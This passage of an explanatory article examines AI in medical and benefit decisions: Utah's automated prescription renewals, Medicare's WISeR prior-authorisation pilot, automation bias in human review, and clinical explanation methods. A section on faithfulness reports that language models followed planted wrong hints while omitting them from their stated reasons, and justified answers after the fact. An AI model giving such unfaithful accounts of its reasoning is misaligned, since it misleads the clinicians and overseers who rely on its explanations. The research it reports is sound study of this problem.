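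Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would reduce the 87 unnecessary escalations, but it could also add to the 65 questionable approvals. After such a change, the earlier agreement rate would no longer apply, so physicians should check every case again.

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called in April for the state to suspend the pilot. They had not been consulted before launch, and they argued that a renewal is an occasion to reassess the patient. Officials refused the next day because a physician still reviewed every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). This is a fair defence of the first stage, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the last stage, when most patients will receive their medicine without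 a physician looking at the case. The American College of Physicians (ACP) makes that objection directly, and the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) also backed suspension.

The evidence before launch was thin. Doctronic's proposal cites a study, co-written by the company's founders, in which the system's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. Urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a heart drug. The study found no invented clinical facts, but with only 500 cases, the true rate of such errors could be as high as about 0.6%.

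A more serious weakness is that the system depends on what patients know. A patient can report a rash, but only a blood test would reveal a failing kidney. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to the patient's health record, and the slides for the medical board list stricter record requirements among the pilot's improvements. Renewing a drug that needs regular blood tests should require a recent result.

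Oversight of the pilot is also in dispute. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that none of the five members of the board overseeing it was a doctor. The state has since set up a working group with the medical board. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can waive only its own rules, which leaves open whether Nolla Health's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

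After seven months, Doctronic was still in the first stage, though the company told Perrone that it expected to move to full automation soon. Its initial term ran until October 2026, and continuing beyond that requires a new decision by the state.

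## Human review that can change the outcome

Utah's physicians review the prescription system's recommendations, and most rules on high-stakes AI depend on a similar check. But people who have seen a machine's answer often judge a case differently than they would have alone.

### When review helps and when it hurts

Suppose a system errs in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a reviewer working without it would get 90 of those 100 right. If automation bias means that the reviewer catches only 40 of the errors after seeing the system's answers, 60 errors remain instead of 10. A hospital that tested its doctors and its software separately would miss this problem.

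Reviewers can also override correct outputs. The system was right in the other 900 cases, so even a small rate of wrong overrides adds many errors.

| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | Errors missed | Errors added | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 3% | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| 5% | 60 | 45 | 105 |

In the last row, review makes the decisions slightly worse than the system's own. The break-even point is 40 wrong overrides in 900, or 4.4%, and it falls as systems improve. If a better system errs in only 10 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer still catches 40% of the errors, four wrong overrides in 990 (0.4%) cancel the benefit. These totals count all errors equally, so review may still be worthwhile if it prevents deaths while adding some minor mistakes.

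### Experiments with wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of cancer suspicion. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each one. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%. No comparison group read the same images without suggestions, so some of the gap may reflect harder images.

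More recent trials use language models. Qazi and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning among Physicians Trained in AI*, randomised 44 physicians in Pakistan. Each diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available, and for one group the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 85% without the planted errors and 73% with them, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output, so training alone did not protect them. The trial was small, though, and getting wrong advice in half the cases is far from normal use.

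*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of primary care clinics in Africa in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations (58%) ended up in the final clinical record. Their presence in the record doesn't prove that patients came to harm.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal et al., 2023) found that radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. On average, seeing the predictions did not improve their diagnoses, even though the system was more accurate than most of them.

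### People and AI together

Adding a doctor can make a good model's answers worse. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

A more structured way of working produced better results in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2026). Seventy clinicians and an AI system assessed each case separately, and the system then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% with ordinary reference tools. The AI alone scored 90%, but the difference from the two groups that used it was not statistically significant.

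*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Combining them tended to help where people were better than the AI, perhaps because they could tell when to trust it, and to hurt where the AI was better.

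This is a serious problem for human review as a long-term safeguard, since AI is overtaking people at more and more tasks. The best remaining case for human review is when the reviewer has information the system lacks. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is struggling to breathe, whereas the participants in most of these experiments had the same written information as the model.

### Green's critique and the replies

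In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and made two objections. First, people can't provide the oversight the policies require, for the reasons the experiments show. Second, the policies can legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a doubtful algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, and if the algorithm then causes harm, the official takes the blame instead of the managers who bought it or the company that built it.

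Before using an algorithm, Green would require an agency to justify the choice and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would have a say in whether to approve it. The Dutch childcare case supports the second objection, since civil servants reviewed every flagged file but parents still had little protection.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that besides correcting errors, a reviewer may take responsibility, slow down a process that is moving too fast, or treat the affected person with dignity. A reviewer who catches few errors may still do these other jobs well, but lawmakers should specify which job they have in mind. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) argues that oversight can work if the reviewer has the power to intervene, enough understanding of the system, self-control and the right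 intentions. An employer can influence all four of these conditions.

These replies weaken the first objection more than the second. Green's evidence counts against untested oversight, and an agency that could show its reviewers catch 80% of errors would come much closer to meeting his standard. But few laws require that figure, so an agency can still cite an untested reviewer as its safeguard. Removing the reviewer without fixing the system would have been worse in the first example, because 40 errors would have gone uncaught.

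### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. Its traditional version rarely required prior authorisation until 1 January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) started the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model in six states. *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* gives the model's end date as 31 December 2031. In each state, a technology company uses AI to review requests for more than a dozen services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine. The software may approve a request on its own, but a human clinician must review every denial.

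The companies earn more when Medicare pays for less. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that they receive a share of "averted expenses", whereas Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, puts the share at up to 20%. A company earns nothing from a denial that a patient overturns on appeal, and CMS also adjusts pay for quality. But according to records EFF obtained in a lawsuit, low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. A company could make up for a 10% cut by averting about 11% more spending. The companies that employ the human reviewers therefore have a financial reason to prefer denials, though this doesn't prove that any of them denies care for money.

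The most quoted figures come from Texas, where the company is Cohere Health. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, relying on Washington Post Intelligence, reports that about 62% of requests win approval on the first submission and 84% after physician review. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) presents the same figures as a sign that the AI denies too much care. Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) goes further and treats 62% as the AI model's own approval rate. If both percentages refer to the same requests, there are two ways to read them:

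- *The 62% is what the software approved alone.* It passed the other 38 of every 100 requests to clinicians, who approved 22 and denied 16. On this reading, the software had not denied anything, and human review led to approval in 58% of the cases it received.
- *The 62% is the result of the whole first submission.* Clinicians had then already signed 38 denials, and 22 were reversed after the doctor sent more documents or spoke to another physician. Either the first review was poor or the original requests were incomplete.

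The first reading seems more likely. West reports in *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* that Cohere told the Texas Medical Association in March that it approved most online requests in real time. Cohere's staff told HMP Global Learning Network that the software can approve a request within seconds and that only clinicians can deny one. However, West also describes resubmission and calls between physicians, which fit the second reading. Cohere's chief medical officer told PYMNTS's source that approvals should rise as doctors learn what documents to send, which fits either reading. Outsiders can't tell which reading is right without the underlying counts.

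Both readings undermine the claim that the AI wrongly denied 38% of requests, but neither shows that the final 16% of denials were right. EFF's comparison with Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, is also weak. Medicare Advantage's approval rate of over 92% includes partial approvals and covers many kinds of care, while WISeR covers only services that CMS already suspects are overused.

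Results elsewhere vary widely. Humata Health, the Oklahoma company, approves 88% of requests immediately and sends the rest to a doctor and a nurse, its chief executive told Think Global Health. Virtix Health, in Washington state, denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF. Differences in paperwork or local medical practice may explain part of the gap, but CMS should find out whether the companies' reviewers apply the same standard.

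It isn't clear who makes the final decision. An engineer at one of the companies told Think Global Health that CMS employees do, but the Government Accountability Office concluded in May that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies, Hanson reports.

CMS wrote to four of the six companies in the first three months. The letters became public in October through EFF's lawsuit, and Hanson describes their contents.

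| Date in 2026 | Company and state | What CMS complained of |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of three |
| 20 February | Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline |
| 27 February | Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| 17 March | Virtix, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" |

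CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payment. It also required a plan from Virtix for missing the 72-hour decision deadline, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). Genzeon accepted full responsibility for its backlog, and Zyter said its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. Innovaccer had warned CMS about a month before launch that its software was not fully tested, and planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

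Most of these complaints concern delays and paperwork, which are easy to measure. Only the letter to Virtix questions the denials themselves. None of the letters includes data on how often clinicians disagreed with the software or how long they spent on a case, so the letters don't show whether the required human review works.

The delays still affected patients. Hanson reports that in an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to be finished in about two weeks took four to eight weeks just to get approved. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes an Oklahoma rancher who spent ten hours on the road to get one spinal injection because he learned of the new rule only when he arrived. Virtix called such problems a natural part of a pilot, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare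 review program* (2026).

Congress may still end the pilot. A House committee approved a ban on funding it in June, but the bill stalled, and in July the Senate voted 46–50 against considering a repeal. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026.

### Designing a better review

Requiring a person to sign off on a decision does little good if they have no time to consider it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account, but nobody can read a medical record in that time. The comparison below covers the main ways to make review more than a formality.

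| Design | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the case before seeing the output | Records an independent opinion | Takes more time, and reviewers can still change a correct answer to a wrong one |
| Planting known errors | Measures how many errors reviewers catch | Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted cases |
| Setting a minimum time or a maximum caseload | Makes reading the evidence possible | Reviewers may use the time badly |
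| Giving real authority to overrule | Lets a correct judgement change the result | Does nothing if the reviewer never disagrees |
| Tracking override rates | Reveals reviewers who almost always agree | Can't distinguish good overrides from bad ones |

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's advice is the most direct answer to automation bias, but an incomplete one. Rosbach and colleagues (2024) tested this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in images before and after seeing an AI system's estimate. Their overall accuracy improved, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct initial estimate. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, although it seemed to make the errors larger. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between judging before and after seeing the AI's advice. Judging first is therefore most worthwhile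 for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as stopping a benefit.

Planting errors in the system's output is a way to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, which is the figure Green's critics need. If a reviewer catches 20 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The software must reveal each planted error as soon as the reviewer has decided, before anyone acts on the decision. The planted errors should also resemble the system's real ones, because a reviewer who spots a child's dose on an adult's chart may still miss a plausible but wrong diagnosis.

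Override rates are easier to collect, and they set an upper limit on the number of errors caught. If a system errs in 10% of cases and reviewers override only 2%, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. A high rate is harder to interpret because some overrides may be wrong. The reviewer in the first example, who wrongly overrides 3% of correct outputs, would override 67 outputs in 1,000, but 27 of those outputs would have been correct. An auditor needs the override log and a sample of re-examined cases to tell correct overrides from wrong ones.

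Reviewers' authority also depends on practical details. If accepting an output takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification, a tired nurse will accept more outputs. The deployer can require a short reason for both. It should also keep reviewers' pay and promotion independent of how often they agree with the system or refuse a claim. This is the safeguard WISeR most obviously lacks at company level.

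### Correcting a system that keeps working

When an AI system makes only one prediction, a reviewer normally needs to overrule it only once. A system that follows a patient for several days will make more decisions after a correction, and those may also be wrong. Chen and colleagues tested this in ClinTraj, a November 2026 study. They replayed 300 past cases step by step, giving AI systems only the information available at each point, and clinicians rated a sample of the decisions.

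A reviewer who checks only the final diagnosis would miss dangerous decisions made before it. In the cases from a Chinese hospital, 55% of the runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The most common failure was leaving out an urgent action.

The researchers then continued 150 runs from the first serious error in each, using different versions of feedback. In one version, they told the system only that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider. In another, they explained the problem, the right action and the reason for it.

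| Result | Rejection alone | Correction with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Original error resolved at the next step | 25% | 74% |
| Error resolved and the next decision acceptable and safe | 15% | 56% |
| New, unrelated unsafe decision within two steps | 20% | 30% |

Detailed corrections worked as well in ordinary prose as in a fixed format, so doctors don't need a special form. But even after a detailed correction, only about 40% of runs recovered safely when new problems across both steps were counted. The corrections themselves were rarely at fault; Chen and colleagues suggest that the systems kept applying them after new test results had made them out of date. The increase in new unsafe decisions is uncertain, plausibly between 2 and 19 percentage points.

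The experiment probably shows human correction at its best, because researchers had already found the errors and prepared the feedback, whereas a busy doctor has to notice the error first. But most of the systems were fairly small open-weight models, and stronger models may use corrections better. Clinicians also disagreed a good deal about what counts as potentially harmful. Even so, a hospital should assume that a bare "reject" button can stop a system but can't correct its work, and should have someone check the next few decisions after any correction.

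### Article 14 and Colorado's right to review

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware of the danger of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
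- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

Under Article 26, deployers must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Both duties take effect with the Act's other high-risk duties, in December 2027 or August 2028.

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but the trial of trained physicians in Pakistan showed that awareness is a weak remedy. The article sets no minimum for the share of errors reviewers must catch or the time they spend on each case. It also doesn't require a person to approve each output, except in some uses of biometric identification. A deployer could meet much of what it lists with a training course and an override button. Regulators could use the word "effectively" to ask for more, such as results from tests with planted errors.

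From 1 January 2027, Colorado's law lets a person who receives an adverse decision that AI materially influenced ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration. It defines this review more strictly than the EU does. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision and training for the task, must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. For a refused loan, this means looking at the applicant's income records as well as the system's score. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limits, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind its output.

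The definition addresses several of the failures in the experiments, but the right to review is narrower. A deployer has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a company that issues thousands of refusals a day will want to interpret that phrase in its own favour. Only the attorney general can enforce the duty, and most hospitals and insurers are exempt. Some other states regulate insurers directly. According to Crowell & Moring, Arizona requires medical directors to use independent judgement when denying prior authorisation and not to rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

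A right to review that depends on a request also misses everyone who doesn't make one. If a lender wrongly refuses 50 people and one in ten asks for a review, 45 wrong refusals stand even if the reviewer corrects every error they see. To find some of the others, the lender can have the same reviewer re-examine a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

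## Explaining an output to the professional who uses it

A reviewer who can overrule a system still has to know when to do so, and developers add explanations to help. Explanations of why a system flagged a patient, for example, are meant to help a doctor accept sound outputs and reject faulty ones. In trials since 2022, explanations have helped more with accepting sound outputs than with rejecting faulty ones.

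### The main kinds of explanation

The simplest option is an interpretable model, which a person can understand without further explanation. The qSOFA score, for patients with a suspected infection, gives one point each for confusion, fast breathing and low blood pressure. A nurse can work it out by hand and see why a patient scored two. But an interpretable model isn't necessarily accurate. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which writes international treatment guidelines, advised hospitals in 2021 not to rely on qSOFA as their only screening tool.

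A black box is a model that is too complicated for a person to follow, or whose owner keeps its workings secret. For these models, developers add a post-hoc explanation, which means they use a second method to explain the output after the model has run.

| Explanation | What the professional sees | What it should show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | The whole rule or points score | How the inputs produced the output | Whether the rule is right |
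| Feature attribution | A figure for each input, such as "lactate: +25 points" | How far each input moved the output | The pattern the model has learned |
| Image heat map | Coloured areas on a scan | Which areas affected the output most | What the model responded to in those areas |
| Similar past cases | Earlier images with known diagnoses | Which cases the model treats as alike | Which likeness mattered |
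| Written reasons | A paragraph from a language model | The reasoning behind the answer | Whether that reasoning produced the answer |

Professionals' preferences don't settle which kind of explanation to give them. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff compared three kinds. They liked feature attributions best but found no kind sufficient alone. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a development team expected clinicians to need attributions or heat maps, but the clinicians didn't ask for detailed explanations, and a running graph of the system's recent predictions served them better.

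### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, relies on Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. In a medical model, the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between this patient's predicted risk and a baseline, usually the average prediction for a reference group. The Shapley value of input *i* is

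φ(*i*) = Σ [*s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)],

where *n* is the number of inputs, *S* is a set of inputs that leaves out *i*, *s* is the number of inputs in that set, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. The sum covers every such set. In words, add the inputs one at a time in every possible order, note how far the prediction moves when *i* joins, and take the average.

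Suppose a model predicts sepsis risk using only a patient's age and blood lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen. The baseline risk is 10%. The patient's lactate alone raises the prediction to 30%, age alone to 15%, and both together to 45%.

| Order | Points from lactate | Points from age |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first, then age | 30 − 10 = 20 | 45 − 30 = 15 |
| Age first, then lactate | 45 − 15 = 30 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
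| Average | 25 | 10 |

The two values add up to 35 points, the gap between 10% and 45%. Lactate alone adds 20 points and age alone adds 5, so the other 10 come from the combination. The method splits those 10 points equally between lactate and age, so the doctor can't see that the model treats high lactate as more worrying in this patient because of their age.

These figures describe the model, not the disease, so the 25 points don't mean that lowering the patient's lactate would cut the risk of sepsis by 25 points. The infection would still be there. Misreading the figures could be more dangerous with the first Epic sepsis model, which used antibiotic orders as a sign of infection. An attribution chart could show antibiotics raising a patient's risk, and a doctor who read it as medical advice would withhold the treatment. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may mistake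 such associations for causes. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, add that attributions show which inputs mattered most but not what the model has learned about them.

The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking. Suppose the software compares the same patient with intensive care patients, most of whom also have high lactate. The baseline might then be 28%, with 30% for lactate alone, 43% for age alone and still 45% for both. Lactate now gets 2 points and age gets 15, although neither the patient nor the model has changed.

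Correlated inputs cause a different problem. To calculate a prediction from lactate alone, the software has to fill in an age. It can take ages from random patients, which may create impossible combinations, such as a newborn with dementia. Or it can take them only from patients with similar lactate, but this can give credit to an input the model never uses, because that input is correlated with one it does use.

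The second approach also spreads credit among duplicates. If the record contains two lactate readings that always match, each gets about 11.7 points. Age gets the same score as each reading only because someone recorded lactate twice. A deployer should therefore ask which reference group and filling method the developer chose, and whether the main factors stay the same under other reasonable choices.

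### The 2023 trial of biased AI

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether image-based explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each was assigned two cases without AI, three with a sound model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half also saw explanations of the model's predictions.

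| AI model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Sound | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost when they used the biased model. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI.

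According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations shown to clinicians highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These highlights were clues that the model was biased, but clinicians may not have understood what they meant, or may have assumed that the model had detected something they had missed.

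### Trials of 2025 and 2026

Several newer trials test written reasons, which are easier to understand than a heat map. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, asked 257 medical students in China to choose medicines in 15 cases, with advice from GPT-4o. Adding written reasons raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Since the advice was right 73% of the time, the average effect was a gain:

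0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = 3.3 points.

If those two effects stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy for any system that is right more than 44% of the time. That gives a hospital a reason to show them if it wants more correct decisions overall. But the explanations also made the system's errors harder to catch, which is a concern for a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch them. Showing probabilities didn't help. When the AI was wrong, reasons lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when shown with a probability and by 3.1 points when shown with a plain recommendation.

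Beginners may gain less than average from explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 novice medical students in which misleading explanations reduced accuracy and correct ones did not significantly improve it.

Qualified doctors are also open to persuasion. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 71% to 83% with a language model's help. When the physicians were wrong and the model was right, they switched answers in 34% of cases if the advice had no supporting citation and in 77% if it had one. When they were right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 92% of cases without a citation but only 35% with one. The cited and uncited answers may have differed in other ways, so the citation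 may not account for the whole change. Still, a hospital can't assume that references make bad advice easier to spot.

The most favourable result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasons scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, and 12.2 points higher than those without AI. Those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, did not score significantly higher than those without AI.

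Part of the advantage came from better answers, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it didn't. The benefit of the reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer statistically significant in the cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format. The figures give little support to Spitzer and colleagues' suggestion that the reasoning helped radiologists find errors, at least in comparison with a plain answer. Where both the diagnosis and the reasoning were wrong, radiologists followed 30% of the step-by-step answers and 31% of the plain ones. They also followed correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was wrong (94%) as when it was right (91%).

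*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four displays for diagnosing skin conditions: the prediction alone, a heat map, similar cases and written reasons. Of the four, written reasons raised the accuracy of 623 lay people the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong, by 21 points compared with 15 for the prediction alone. The accuracy of the 153 primary care physicians rose by about 26 points with the prediction alone and 18 with written reasons. That difference was not statistically significant, although Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians did best without explanations.

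Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues treat as a sign of resilience. But on their own the physicians named the right condition first in only 11.5% of cases, so there were few correct answers that a wrong prediction could change. The finding that experts resist bad explanations should be tested on cases that experts normally get right. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) says the trial was published in a journal in August 2026, but the trial's written explanations came from GPT-4V, a much older model.

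Older forms of explanation have also added little in most trials. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy in reading brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction, but only to 88.5% when a heat map was added. One exception is *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, in which eight clinicians chose insulin doses more accurately with explained advice, while advice without an explanation helped little. In the review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, made no difference in six and worsened performance in two.

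### Whether written reasons match what drove the answer

A model can give a medically sound reason that played no part in producing its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what produced the output. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) traces the evidence back to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that irrelevant cues could change a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found that models also justified answers after the fact in response to ordinary prompts, at rates that varied widely between models.

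In the clearest medical test, Afolabi and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions and added a hint naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option 74–85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65–74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasons, while Claude did in about half of cases. In a hospital, the hint could be a referral letter with the wrong diagnosis. A doctor who wanted a second opinion might get the letter's diagnosis back, with reasons that mention only the symptoms.

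A second kind of test removes a stated reason from the question and checks whether the answer changes. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, it changed about 10% of the time. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested six mostly small models on 150 questions and found that the answer changed 23% of the time. In one question about a newborn, a model diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It gave the same answer when the question left out the baby's facial features, which it had cited, but a different one when the question left out the heart defect.

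These low percentages are weaker evidence than they look. A good paediatrician might also keep a diagnosis with one sign missing, because the other signs still support it. The same effect could explain why removing a reason changed the answer more often when the model had been wrong (40%) than when it had been right (21%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that correct answers often come from shortcuts. But easy questions contain several clues to the same answer, while a weakly supported wrong answer may change after almost any edit. The hint test avoids this problem because the researchers know what changed the answer and can check whether the model mentioned it.

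Bolla and colleagues also found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 9% of the concepts they cited. Different wording may explain some of that gap. Even so, a hospital that uses one model to check another shouldn't assume that models that agree on a diagnosis also agree on the reasons for it. Hospitals can now use much stronger models than most of the ones in these studies, so they should repeat the hint test on the model they plan to use.

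A model's stated reasons can be useful even when they don't reflect how it arrived at its answer. If a tool cites a potassium result and links to it, the doctor can open the result and judge whether it supports the diagnosis. But the doctor can't use such reasons to predict when the model will fail. Because doctors can check them, links to the record and to guidelines are a better response to the FDA's demand that clinicians be able to review the basis of advice than a model's account of its own reasoning.

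### Readable models, validation or fault-finding

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin reasons that an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the professional can't tell which. Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful items such as laboratory results or past loans. For example, a three-rule model based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that American courts use. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, doubts that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

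A readable model can expose a fault that testing would miss. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana and colleagues built a readable model of the risk of dying from pneumonia, and it treated asthma as lowering that risk. This was true in the hospital records because patients with asthma went straight to intensive care, which helped more of them survive. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent away people who needed urgent treatment. The model would have looked accurate when tested on past records, but doctors who read it could see the problem and remove it.

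In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations but propose a different remedy. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises their position as being that common methods may fail to make individual decisions transparent or expose bias, and shouldn't replace rigorous validation. For example, a heat map may highlight the correct part of a lung, but the doctor still has to guess what the model responded to there, and may give it too much credit. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* adds that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

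The two sides differ most over images, where nobody can write a short list of rules for reading a scan. Rudin's research group has developed image models that compare parts of a new image with parts of earlier ones. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested a model of this type with ten clinicians, who estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's estimates cut the clinicians' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Seeing the comparisons as well brought it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not significant, and some clinicians did worse. The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit, but it does not support the idea that a more interpretable design is enough to improve decisions.

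Others defend post-hoc explanations as a way for developers and auditors to find faults before launch. In 2018, Zech and colleagues used heat maps to show that a pneumonia model was responding partly to the metal markers technicians place beside patients during X-rays. The markers differed between hospitals, so they helped the model identify where an image came from. A developer can look through hundreds of heat maps for this kind of pattern, while a doctor sees one at a time and has a patient waiting. This may be why similar heat maps didn't help the clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues.

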